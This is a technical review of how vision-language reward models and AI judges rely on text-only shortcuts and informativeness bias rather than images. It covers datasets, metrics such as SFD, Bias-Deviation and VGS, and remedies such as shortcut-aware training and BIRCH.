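Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, created POVID using about 17,000 existing answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V wrote the rejected versions by adding objects that often occur together, changing how objects relate to one another, or altering details such as colours.

In one example, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The chosen answer says yes and mentions a sunset, a lake and the sky. The rejected answer says no, describes a man on an ice field, and adds that a few buildings seem to be visible in the distance. You need the photograph to know whether there is a lake. But a reward model can learn without it that answers with irrelevant details, such as the buildings, are usually rejected.

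Li and colleagues identified this pattern in POVID. When they slightly reworded both answers in one pair, neither the ordinary model nor the text-only model ranked the correct answer higher. The text-only model's 99.5% accuracy is much stronger evidence than this single example that the wording reveals the label.

Length is another cue. The shorter answer is preferred in roughly two thirds of POVID pairs, whereas the longer one is preferred in about two thirds of RLHF-V pairs, so a model that learned to prefer short answers from POVID would do badly on RLHF-V. But when Li and colleagues dropped test pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. Other cues, such as an irrelevant detail about buildings, remain even when both answers have the same number of words.

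RLHF-V's high text-only accuracy is more surprising, because its creators tried to prevent this problem. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, describe the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.

Here Y_p is the behaviour people actually prefer, Y_s is a superficial pattern that accompanies it, and Y_n is random variation in wording. Annotators corrected only the wrong parts of each answer, on average 2.65 passages in about 64 words. Yu and colleagues argued that this excludes Y_s and Y_n, yet a reward model without images still picked the corrected version 85.5% of the time. One possible explanation is that human corrections read differently from the chatbot's own text. Another is that the reward model learned which claims chatbots tend to invent, which is useful but doesn't replace checking the image.

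In the VLFeedback dataset, GPT-4V rated answers from several models, including its own. It gave its own answers the highest ratings, and *VLFeedback* (2024) acknowledges that GPT-4V may favour its own traits and detailed answers. *Silkie* (2023), an earlier paper on this data, reports that the scores for accuracy about the image were distributed much like those for helpfulness, and suggests that how helpful an answer seemed influenced both scores. If so, a reward model could predict many of the labels from how detailed and polished an answer is.

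Researchers noticed this risk early. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) describes a first version of a preference dataset in which GPT-4 had rewritten the chosen answers, but the rejected ones came straight from a vision-language model. Preference training could have taught a model to favor GPT-4's style instead of accuracy, so the team made the two styles more alike.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

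To measure how much text-only shortcuts affect an ordinary reward model, Li and colleagues trained a text-only twin from the same starting weights and on the same pairs, but without the images. They used the twin to divide each out-of-distribution test set into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) is the difference in the ordinary model's accuracy between the two groups:

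SFD = accuracy where the twin is right − accuracy where the twin is wrong.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pairs, the twin gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The ordinary model gets 510 of the 600 right (85%) and 180 of the 400 (45%), so its SFD is 40 points. Its overall accuracy of 69% doesn't show that it does worse than guessing when the wording misleads.

In the real tests, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. SFD would be 100 for an exact copy of the twin and about zero for a model whose errors were unrelated to the twin's.

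But the average is hard to interpret without a baseline. Both models will tend to fail on a pair with a wrong label or a very subtle difference, which raises SFD even if neither relies on a shortcut. Two text-only models from separate training runs would also disagree on some pairs, so a model that ignored images could still score well below 100. Li and colleagues report neither baseline. SFD is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of training a reward model than for estimating how many of a model's judgments depend on wording alone.

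### Training with a text-only twin

Cleaning the data is impractical, Li and colleagues argue, because large datasets contain many shortcuts that people can't see. Their method, shortcut-aware training, keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts:

1. Start with two identical reward models. Give the main model the full pairs and the twin the same pairs without images.
2. For each pair, calculate the Bradley-Terry loss of the main model (L) and of the twin (L_t).
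3. Calculate the pair's weight, w = L_t / (L + L_t).
4. Train the main model on w × L, treating w as a fixed number, and train the twin on its ordinary loss.
5. Discard the twin after training.

Two invented pairs show the effect. "Gap" is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's.

| Pair | Main model's gap | Twin's gap | L | L_t | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording points to the better answer | 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
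| Wording points to the worse answer | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |

The main model has the same confidence on both pairs, but the second pair gets six times as much weight in training. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the wording doesn't help.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical justification. Suppose the image would remove a fraction v of the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. If both models are well trained, the weight is roughly 1 / (2 − v), which is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty.

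If the reward model and its twin have the same high loss on a mislabelled pair, the pair's weight is 0.5, almost four times that of the first pair in the table. The method could therefore give labelling errors more influence, which would matter most in noisy datasets. Training a second model also takes extra computation, although the finished reward model needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

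### Results of shortcut-aware training

Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on matching data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six out-of-distribution tests. The method also helped smaller versions of InternVL2, adding 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 6.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 10.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

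Li and colleagues also tried giving ordinary reward models more visual detail by dividing each image into more sub-images. Out-of-distribution accuracy improved somewhat for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but increasing the number of sub-images from 6 to 12 barely changed SFD.

For a more practical test, the team had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used the reward models to pick the best one. GPT-4o graded the picks on MM-Vet, which tests skills such as recognising objects and reading text in images, on LLaVA-Bench, and on a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also sees the image.

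| Training data | Method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

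Shortcut-aware training did better in all nine comparisons. It also fixed the cases where an ordinary reward model did worse than no selection, such as the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet. But for two of the three datasets, the improvement was tiny on MMHal-Bench, the benchmark that most directly tests for errors about the image.

The results are good evidence that the method helps reward models generalize to new data, but only indirect evidence that it makes them rely more on the images. Li and colleagues did not test the improved models without images or compare their method with one that simply gives less weight to easy pairs, for example by using a second image-trained model in place of the twin. If that alternative worked equally well, the benefit would have little to do with text-only shortcuts.

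### Do these models ignore the images?

A reward model that stays accurate without the images may still use them when it has them. In the example of the person by the water, the photograph and the mention of distant buildings both support the right verdict, so a model that uses both will still be right without the photograph. To find out which matters more, you need pairs in which the picture and the wording support opposite verdicts.

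Published results suggest that the ordinary models make at least some use of the images. The VLFeedback model was less accurate without the images at test time, and more visual detail helped the other two on unfamiliar data.

Accuracy without images also depends heavily on the test. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that, without the image, Google's Gemma 3 keeps about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions but scores zero on a task that requires grounding. Li and colleagues' 97% retention therefore reflects the three datasets at least as much as the models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues found that text-only preferences can replace image preferences on some public benchmarks, so scores on those benchmarks can be ambiguous in the same way.

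Prompted judges may not have learned from these preference pairs, so we can't infer from tests on trained scalar models how much a prompted judge relies on the image.

### Similar results with other data and models

*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave earlier evidence of the same problem in DPO. It compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the same 10,000 pairs from the Silkie data, one with the images and one without. The version trained without images did as well or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. This suggests that DPO had gained little from the images, although the test measured the chatbot's answers, not its accuracy as an implicit reward model.

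Wang and colleagues then added training pairs in which the answer is the same but one image is the original and the other is a small random crop of it. A model can't use the wording to predict the label of such a pair. Together with a loss term that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less probable, these pairs raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.28 to 2.96 and cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 56% to 42%. The chatbot also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the images, so some of the improvement may come from saying less.

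Newer datasets have similar weaknesses. *DT2IT-MRM* argues that stronger models wrote most of the chosen answers in MM-RLHF, so a reward model can learn to recognise those models' style. To avoid this, the paper uses a single model to write all the candidate answers to each prompt. If they are all good, the same model answers again from a noisy copy of the image, which produces errors in the same style.

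| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 50,000 | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 317,000 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% |

The model trained on MM-RLHF did very well on the benchmark from the same source but barely beat guessing on VL-RewardBench, a pattern similar to the one Li and colleagues found. But the new data differ in more than style. GPT-5.2 labelled them using reference answers, so the labels may be more accurate. The main experiments also include no test without images.

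Reward models can also use the order of the answers as a shortcut. *DT2IT-MRM* reports that the original evaluation of R1-Reward always put the chosen answer first. In a new evaluation, R1-Reward scored 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with the 82.2% implied by its published scores. Some of that difference may come from outputs in which the model repeated itself and never gave a usable verdict, but the published figure is no longer a reliable measure of its accuracy.

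*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, by a different Li and colleagues, shows how strongly the choice of rejected answers affects what a reward model learns. When the team used human captions as the chosen answers and a chatbot's captions of the same images as the rejected ones, the reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It also picked the caption with more hallucinations in every best-of-n test. A reward model trained with captions of other images as the rejected answers reached 99% accuracy in training but scored lower on the benchmark than the untrained model.

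Changing a single fact in a caption worked better because it keeps the author and style the same. Even so, the models learned length preferences. About two thirds of the edited captions were exactly as long as the originals, and the rest were about 5% shorter on average. On the benchmark's bias pairs, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 18.7%, because one had come to favour longer answers and the other shorter ones.

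Reweighting has been tested less thoroughly on current models. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a related method that adjusts the weight of training pairs based on how sensitive a reward model is to shortcuts, but tests it only on text.

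## Do judges change their verdict when the image is missing or wrong?

Many judges barely change their verdicts when the image is missing or wrong. Removing the images from VL-RewardBench lowered six judges' accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. In a larger test, several well-known models gave answers almost the same score when a black picture replaced the real one, although others, such as Gemini 3 Pro, gave much lower scores. These results are weaker evidence that judges ignore images than they appear, because a judge can still make sensible guesses from the wording alone. Other experiments show that images help judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

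Most of the judges in these tests are general-purpose models that follow written instructions, so the shortcuts in datasets such as POVID probably don't explain their behaviour.

### Accuracy with and without the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges with and without the images on VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark with 7,756 answer pairs and human preferences. The last column gives the loss on MLLM-as-a-Judge when the images are removed. A negative number means the judge did better without them.

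| Judge | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, no image | Loss | Loss on MLLM-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 56.0% | 54.1% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44.8% | 42.6% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

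Zou and colleagues' conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images is too strong for VL-RewardBench, where the images supplied about 30% to 40% of three judges' small margins over chance. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 11.1 points above that with the images and 7.9 points above it without them, so it retained 71% of its margin. Gemini retained 59% and Llama 58%. The conclusion fits MLLM-as-a-Judge better, where GPT-4o retained 94%.

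As with translated pairs, a small loss of accuracy can also hide many changed verdicts.

These scores are not comparable with other published results on VL-RewardBench, because the team first corrected labels it considered wrong. Some corrections involve taste as well as fact. For a photograph of a street lined with flags, the original label marks an answer that counts 27 flags as better. The team prefers an answer that says there are too many to count, since there are clearly more than 27.

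### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues propose that, instead of relying on the image, judges favour the more informative answer, the one that adds more facts, context or explanation to a minimal reply. They call this informativeness bias.

In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer says the name is not visible in the photograph. The other gives a name and falsely claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the name, but when the team asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the photograph does not show the name. The paper supports this part of its argument with examples, so it is unclear how often judges overlook errors they can see.

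To measure the bias, the team had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, using only the text. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 91% to 94% of a sample. The team then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one:

informativeness bias = accuracy where the more informative answer is better − accuracy where the less informative answer is better.

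The results on MLLM-as-a-Judge show a large gap for every judge.

| Judge | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs, so GPT-4o still scored 66.5% overall. If that share were 50%, GPT-4o would score about 56%.

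Part of the gap may come from judges following their instructions rather than from a fault in the judges. Common instructions ask them to consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and a judge can assess the last four from the text alone.

Labelling errors also widen the gap. Suppose 10% of the human labels were wrong at random. Because the more informative answer usually wins, about 23% of the pairs where it was marked as the loser would be mislabelled, but only 4% of the others. A perfect judge would then score 77% on the first group and 96% on the second, a gap of 19 points. The team's corrections should have reduced this effect, and GPT-4o's gap is far larger, at 59 points.

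Length explains some of the bias. GPT-4o padded the shorter answer in each pair with repetition until the two were within five words of each other. On VL-RewardBench, this reduced GPT-4o's own bias as a judge from 58.6 to 45.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 31.6 to 26.0. However, the padding may have created a new problem, because a judge that penalizes repetition would mark down the padded answer, which is usually the less informative one.

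On pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, the image improved every judge's accuracy more than it did on other pairs, and removing the images increased the bias by up to 18.6 points. The judges therefore use the image to some extent, but they often give more weight to the extra detail in an answer.

### BIRCH: correct the answers, then compare

Zou and colleagues offer a remedy called BIRCH, which needs no training. The same model does all the work:

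1. It checks each answer against the image and corrects it. For a photograph of an aircraft, it might change "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and add that the exact model is uncertain.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.
3. It compares each original answer with the anchor and picks the better one.

The anchor keeps every correct detail from both answers, so the judge can check each claim against it. The team compared BIRCH with two simpler aids: a caption of the image and the judge's own answer to the question. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

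| Judge | No aid | Own caption | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 59.4% | 60.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 59.5% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 56.7% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 56.0% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 46.6% | 47.3% |

All three aids add a step, so extra computation alone can't explain BIRCH's lead. Captions and independent answers often omit the detail in dispute. If a caption omits the park's name, it gives the judge no reason to reject an invented one. A short reference answer can also make the judge reject a true detail. In one case, a judge marked an answer down for correctly describing where a sign stood, because the judge's own answer had not mentioned it.

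On MLLM-as-a-Judge, BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9.3 points and Llama's by 9.8. On the pairs where the less informative answer is better, GPT-4o improved from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. On the other pairs, it improved from 85.3% to 90.1%.

BIRCH depends on how well the judge reads the image, so weak models gain less from it. In one case, an answer gave a figure as 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge copied the error into the anchor. In other cases, the judge still chose the more informative answer even though the anchor was correct. The method also roughly doubles the running time, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B.

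### Nine changes to the input in MM-JudgeBias

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) uses pointwise scores to measure how much a judge's opinion of a single answer depends on the image, which pairwise accuracy can't show. A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores the same answer again after a change to the question or the image. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine types of change. The team tested 26 models, some both with and without extended reasoning.

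The images came from 29 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions about them, and human reviewers rejected any they could answer without the picture. Five of the nine changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so they should lower the score. The other four should not affect it.

| Change | Score should | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Fall | 0.287 |
| Empty question | Fall | 0.317 |
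| Black image and empty question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Unrelated image | Fall | 0.516 |
| Unrelated question | Fall | 0.976 |
| Description of the image added to the question | Stay | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | Stay | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered | Stay | 0.835 |
| Question or keyword written on the image | Stay | 0.874 |

For the first five, the result is a measure called Bias-Deviation. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change,

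Bias-Deviation = average of max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1), over all answers with y > 1.

The denominator is the largest possible drop. Suppose a judge gives three answers 9, 8 and 5 with the right image, and 3, 8 and 7 with a black one. The first answer lost 6 of a possible 8 points, which counts as 0.75. The second stayed the same and the third rose, so both count as 0, and the Bias-Deviation is the average, 0.25. Despite the name, a higher Bias-Deviation is better, and a judge that lowered every score to 1 would get 1.0.

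For the last four changes, the measure is Bias-Conformity, the average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y), which is 1.0 when every score stays the same. A judge that always gave the same score would get 1.0 on Bias-Conformity and zero on Bias-Deviation, so each measure is a check on the other.

The average scores suggest that judges are worse at detecting a mismatched image than a mismatched question. They lowered their scores almost to the minimum when the question did not fit the answer, but only about half as far when the image did not fit. They can evidently give low scores and are good at spotting a mismatch between two pieces of text.

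### Which judges lowered their scores?

The next table gives the Bias-Deviation of selected judges. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before giving its score.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image, no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.838 |
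| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.913 |
| o3, thinking | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1, thinking | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.223 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.420 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 |
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.362 |
| Prometheus-Vision 7B | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.246 |

General ability does not predict these results well. GPT-5.1 is a strong reasoning model, but it still gave answers most of their original score when it saw neither the question nor the picture. Size does not reliably help either, since the larger LLaVA-Critic reacted less than the smaller one to all three changes. Thinking usually made judges react more, except for Qwen3-VL-8B with black images.

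Critic training has not solved the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that the critics do better than one would expect of their base models, but did not test those models.

Prometheus-Vision's figures may be only noise. Bias-Deviation counts only falls in score, so a judge whose scores vary at random will get a positive value. The variance of Prometheus-Vision's scores between repeated runs was 2.4. For an answer that first scored 7, that much random variation would produce a Bias-Deviation of roughly 0.15, close to the critic's results for both black and unrelated images. LLaVA-Critic's scores had a variance of 0.0 between runs, so its small reaction to the images was real.

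A judge can point out a problem in its written reasons and still disregard it. In one sample, the question asks for a sum based on figures in a budget document, which the team replaced with a picture of elephants. The judge wrote that the picture was unrelated but that this did not affect the task, and it checked only whether the answer's arithmetic was consistent.

### What should a judge do without an image?

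Bias-Deviation treats 1 as the ideal score for a black image. But a 1 normally means that an answer is bad, and a judge can't determine that without the picture. Suppose that, from the text alone, an answer is equally likely to deserve a 9 or a 1. A score of 5 would be a reasonable estimate, but if the original score was 9, the Bias-Deviation would be only 0.5.

Some answers are also easy to assess without the picture, despite the human review. One black-image sample asks whether the front of a large logistics building is more likely to be textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The answer chooses metal, partly because warehouses typically use it. A judge could fairly give this answer a good score without seeing the photograph.

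In pairwise tests, too, a judge without the image has nothing better to go on than the wording of the two answers, so GPT-4o's 57.9% on VL-RewardBench without images doesn't by itself show a fault. It would be a fault to rely on the wording when the image is present and contradicts it.

An unrelated image is a clearer test than a black one because it gives the judge evidence that does not support the answer. GPT-5.1's 0.296 for unrelated images is therefore more worrying than its 0.192 for black ones.

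A missing image usually means that an upload or a file path has failed. The most useful thing a judge can do is report it, so that the developer can drop the sample. In GRPO training, giving every answer in the group the same low score would also do little harm, because all the advantages would be zero. Scoring the answers by their wording would be worse, because the chatbot would learn a writing style from answers that were never checked against an image.

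Lee and colleagues let three judges reply "N/A" when they could not assess an answer, but the judges rarely did so when given a black image.

| Judge | Black image | Empty question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.8% | 52.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 16.1% | 51.0% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 4.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL could evidently detect an impossible task, but they mostly did not treat a missing image as one. LLaVA-Critic rarely abstained even when given only the answer, possibly because all its training examples required a verdict.

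More detailed instructions helped judges respond to missing or wrong images. Telling them to break the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and answer in turn raised GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation for black images from 0.111 to 0.372 and LLaVA-Critic 7B's from 0.238 to 0.453. They also reacted more strongly to unrelated images. But the instructions made judges less stable under harmless changes. With the question or a keyword written on the image, LLaVA-Critic's Bias-Conformity fell from 0.864 to 0.735.

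### Evidence that images help

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture of what judges do with images. In the study, judges accepted or rejected single answers to questions about medical scans, charts and photographs that invite hallucinations. Some answers came alone and others with an explanation. The study mainly found that a plausible explanation makes judges more willing to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. This can happen even with questions that the judges answer correctly themselves. The result supports the claim about informativeness bias, which had rested on examples.

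The study separates a judge's willingness to accept answers from its ability to tell right from wrong. It measures that ability with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A judge that rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has a d′ of z(0.8) − z(0.2) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. If it rejected both kinds equally often, its d′ would be zero, however strict or lenient it was.

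Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges under four conditions, three of which included different kinds of explanation. In 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition, d′ was lower with the blank image. These results are not independent, because the same judges and questions recur, and the count does not show how much d′ fell. But such a consistent drop would be surprising if the judges ignored images.

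This is consistent with the small losses on VL-RewardBench, where the judge compares two full-length answers and can draw on many clues in their style and detail. A single answer about a scan or a chart offers fewer such clues, and the team chose subjects in which correctness should depend on the image.

### No image or the wrong image?

A judge that changes its verdict when the image is blank may only be reacting to the absence of a picture. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) compares blank images with mismatched ones on four datasets. The four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank and 57% when it was mismatched. Four general-purpose open-weight judges changed theirs less often with blank images (24%) than with mismatched ones (41%).

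Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the extreme case, at 90% for blank images and 33% for wrong ones. The paper interprets this as a response to whether an image is present, regardless of its content, so it does not use blank images to measure grounding.

*MM-JudgeBias* found the reverse for the same model. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Bias-Deviation of 0.905 for unrelated images and 0.556 for black ones, and the order was the same without thinking. The two studies use different questions and measures. The results may also depend on how obvious the mismatch is, since elephants in place of a budget are easier to notice than one bar chart in place of another. Edits that change a single detail are even harder to notice. A judge's reaction to one kind of wrong image is therefore a poor predictor of its reaction to another.

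### Irrelevant images and judges of text

Images can also affect verdicts that should not depend on them. In September 2026, *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues) tested this with 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be literal or figurative, such as "kicked the bucket". Thirteen judges classified how each sentence used its phrase, on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. They saw each sentence with no image, with an image of the intended meaning, and with an image of the opposite meaning. In the main test, they were told to ignore the image.

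Adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed only 11.6%. All 13 judges changed more labels in response to an added image than to the deleted instruction. With the matching image, GPT-5.2 changed 10.0% of its labels and Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.2%.

The changes did not follow what the images showed. When a judge gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences were toward the meaning shown. Agreement with human annotators barely changed, at 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. The judges gained about as many correct labels as they lost, so the problem would not have shown up in an accuracy score.

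Some of this instability probably comes from the task. People often disagree about the scale's fine distinctions, and a judge that is nearly undecided between two labels may switch after any small change to the input. Among the seven judges that best matched the human annotators, 71% of the label differences between the two images did not cross the line between figurative and literal. Both images were related to the phrase, so the experiment does not show how a completely irrelevant image would affect the labels.

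*MM-JudgeBias* tested pointwise scores on text-only questions with an unrelated or blank image added. GPT-5 mini had a Bias-Conformity of 0.948 in both cases. LLaVA-Critic 7B had 0.953 with an unrelated image and 0.971 with a blank one, so the content of the image had some effect on that model. Developers who use one judge for both text and image questions should leave out any image the question does not need, because telling the judge to ignore it is not a reliable substitute.

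## Does a verdict that ignores an edited image prove that the judge ignores images?

No, a judge may keep its verdict after an edit because it misread the edited picture, even if it reads ordinary pictures well. It helps to also test whether the same judge can spot false claims about the unedited picture. In an audit of nine judges on four datasets, this second test contradicted six results that suggested a judge ignored images, although only two of the six are convincing.

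### A test that makes a false claim true

Replacing an image with a blank or unrelated one removes all the evidence. A more precise test changes one fact in the image so that a false claim becomes true. Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban built such a test, GroundJudge, in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* and worked out what its results can and cannot show.

Suppose the tallest bar in a chart is red, and the judge has to assess reasoning that says it is blue. A good judge rejects the reasoning. The tester then recolours the bar blue, leaves the text unchanged and asks again. The claim is now true, so the verdict should change.

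Some judges change their verdicts after any alteration to the image file. To allow for this, the tester also saves the original picture again with its content unchanged, which is called re-encoding. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates of change:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding.

If a judge changes 50 of 100 verdicts after the edit and 4 after re-encoding, its VGS is 0.46. A judge that never uses the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, but so does one that is always wrong, because both change their verdicts whenever the correct verdict changes. VGS therefore measures whether the image affects the verdict, not whether the verdict is correct.

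The second measurement, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), uses only the original image. The judge scores two versions of the reasoning about that image, one correct and one with a false visual claim. GEDR is the share of cases in which the correct version gets the higher score. A judge that guesses would get 50% at most, and less if it often gives both versions the same score.

### How a missed edit lowers the score

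Khanbayov and Kurban use "reading" for the value on which the verdict relies, such as the colour of the tallest bar. Three steps connect a judge's readings to its scores:

1. On the original chart, the judge scores the correct reasoning higher if it reads the bar as red. GEDR therefore equals its reading accuracy on original images.
2. The judge rejects the claim "blue" on the original chart and accepts it on the edited one only if it now reads the bar as blue. The share of verdicts that change after the edit therefore equals its reading accuracy on edited images.
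3. VGS is that share minus the share that change after re-encoding.

Putting these together gives the drop in reading accuracy that the edit causes:

accuracy on originals − accuracy on edited images = GEDR − VGS − share that change after re-encoding.

VisualPRM-8B is an open reward model that scores each step of a solution to an image-based problem. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 examples, according to *VisualPRM* (2025). Across the four datasets, it averaged 0.85 on GEDR and 0.57 on VGS, and it changed about 3% of its verdicts after re-encoding. The drop is 0.85 − 0.57 − 0.03 = 0.25. By this calculation, VisualPRM reads 85% of the original images correctly but only about 60% of the edited ones. Someone who saw only the VGS of 0.57 might wrongly conclude that it ignores the image nearly half the time.

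VGS cannot exceed GEDR unless an edit makes a picture easier to read. If no edit does, the edited-image test may understate how well a judge reads ordinary images, the kind it will usually assess, but cannot overstate it.

### What the calculation assumes

The identity holds exactly only if the image affects the verdict solely through whether a single reading of it matches the claim. A judge that weighs several visual details at once does not meet this condition.

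The correct and false versions of the reasoning must also be equally plausible as text. If "the tallest bar is blue" sounded less likely than "the tallest bar is red", a judge could get a high GEDR without using the chart.

Finally, a misreading of the original must not match the false claim. If a judge mistakes the red bar for a blue one, it accepts the claim before the edit. When the edit makes the bar blue, the judge reads the chart correctly but gives the same verdict. With many possible colours or numbers, such matches should be rare. But in HallusionBench and MathVista, two of the four datasets, the attribute has only two values, so every misreading of the original matches the false claim. The calculated drop can then be too large or too small.

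Traces of editing could also affect the verdict. To check this, Khanbayov and Kurban edited an irrelevant part of each picture and used that version instead of the re-encoded image. For the eight judges they checked on all four datasets, VGS changed by only 0.025 on average.

### Why models miss edits

Even strong models often miss edits. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 photographs, such as the handlebar from a bicycle, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the originals but only 40% to 70% of the edited copies. Human annotators were right about 98% of the edited copies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 98.5% on the originals and 54.2% on the copies. A judge with the same accuracy would have a VGS of only about 0.54, even though it would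 read almost every unedited photograph correctly.

The edits in this benchmark are unusually difficult because they contradict what people and models know about familiar objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in five earlier models. The models identified familiar things and counted their features perfectly in unaltered pictures, but averaged 17% on counting questions about altered ones, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe.

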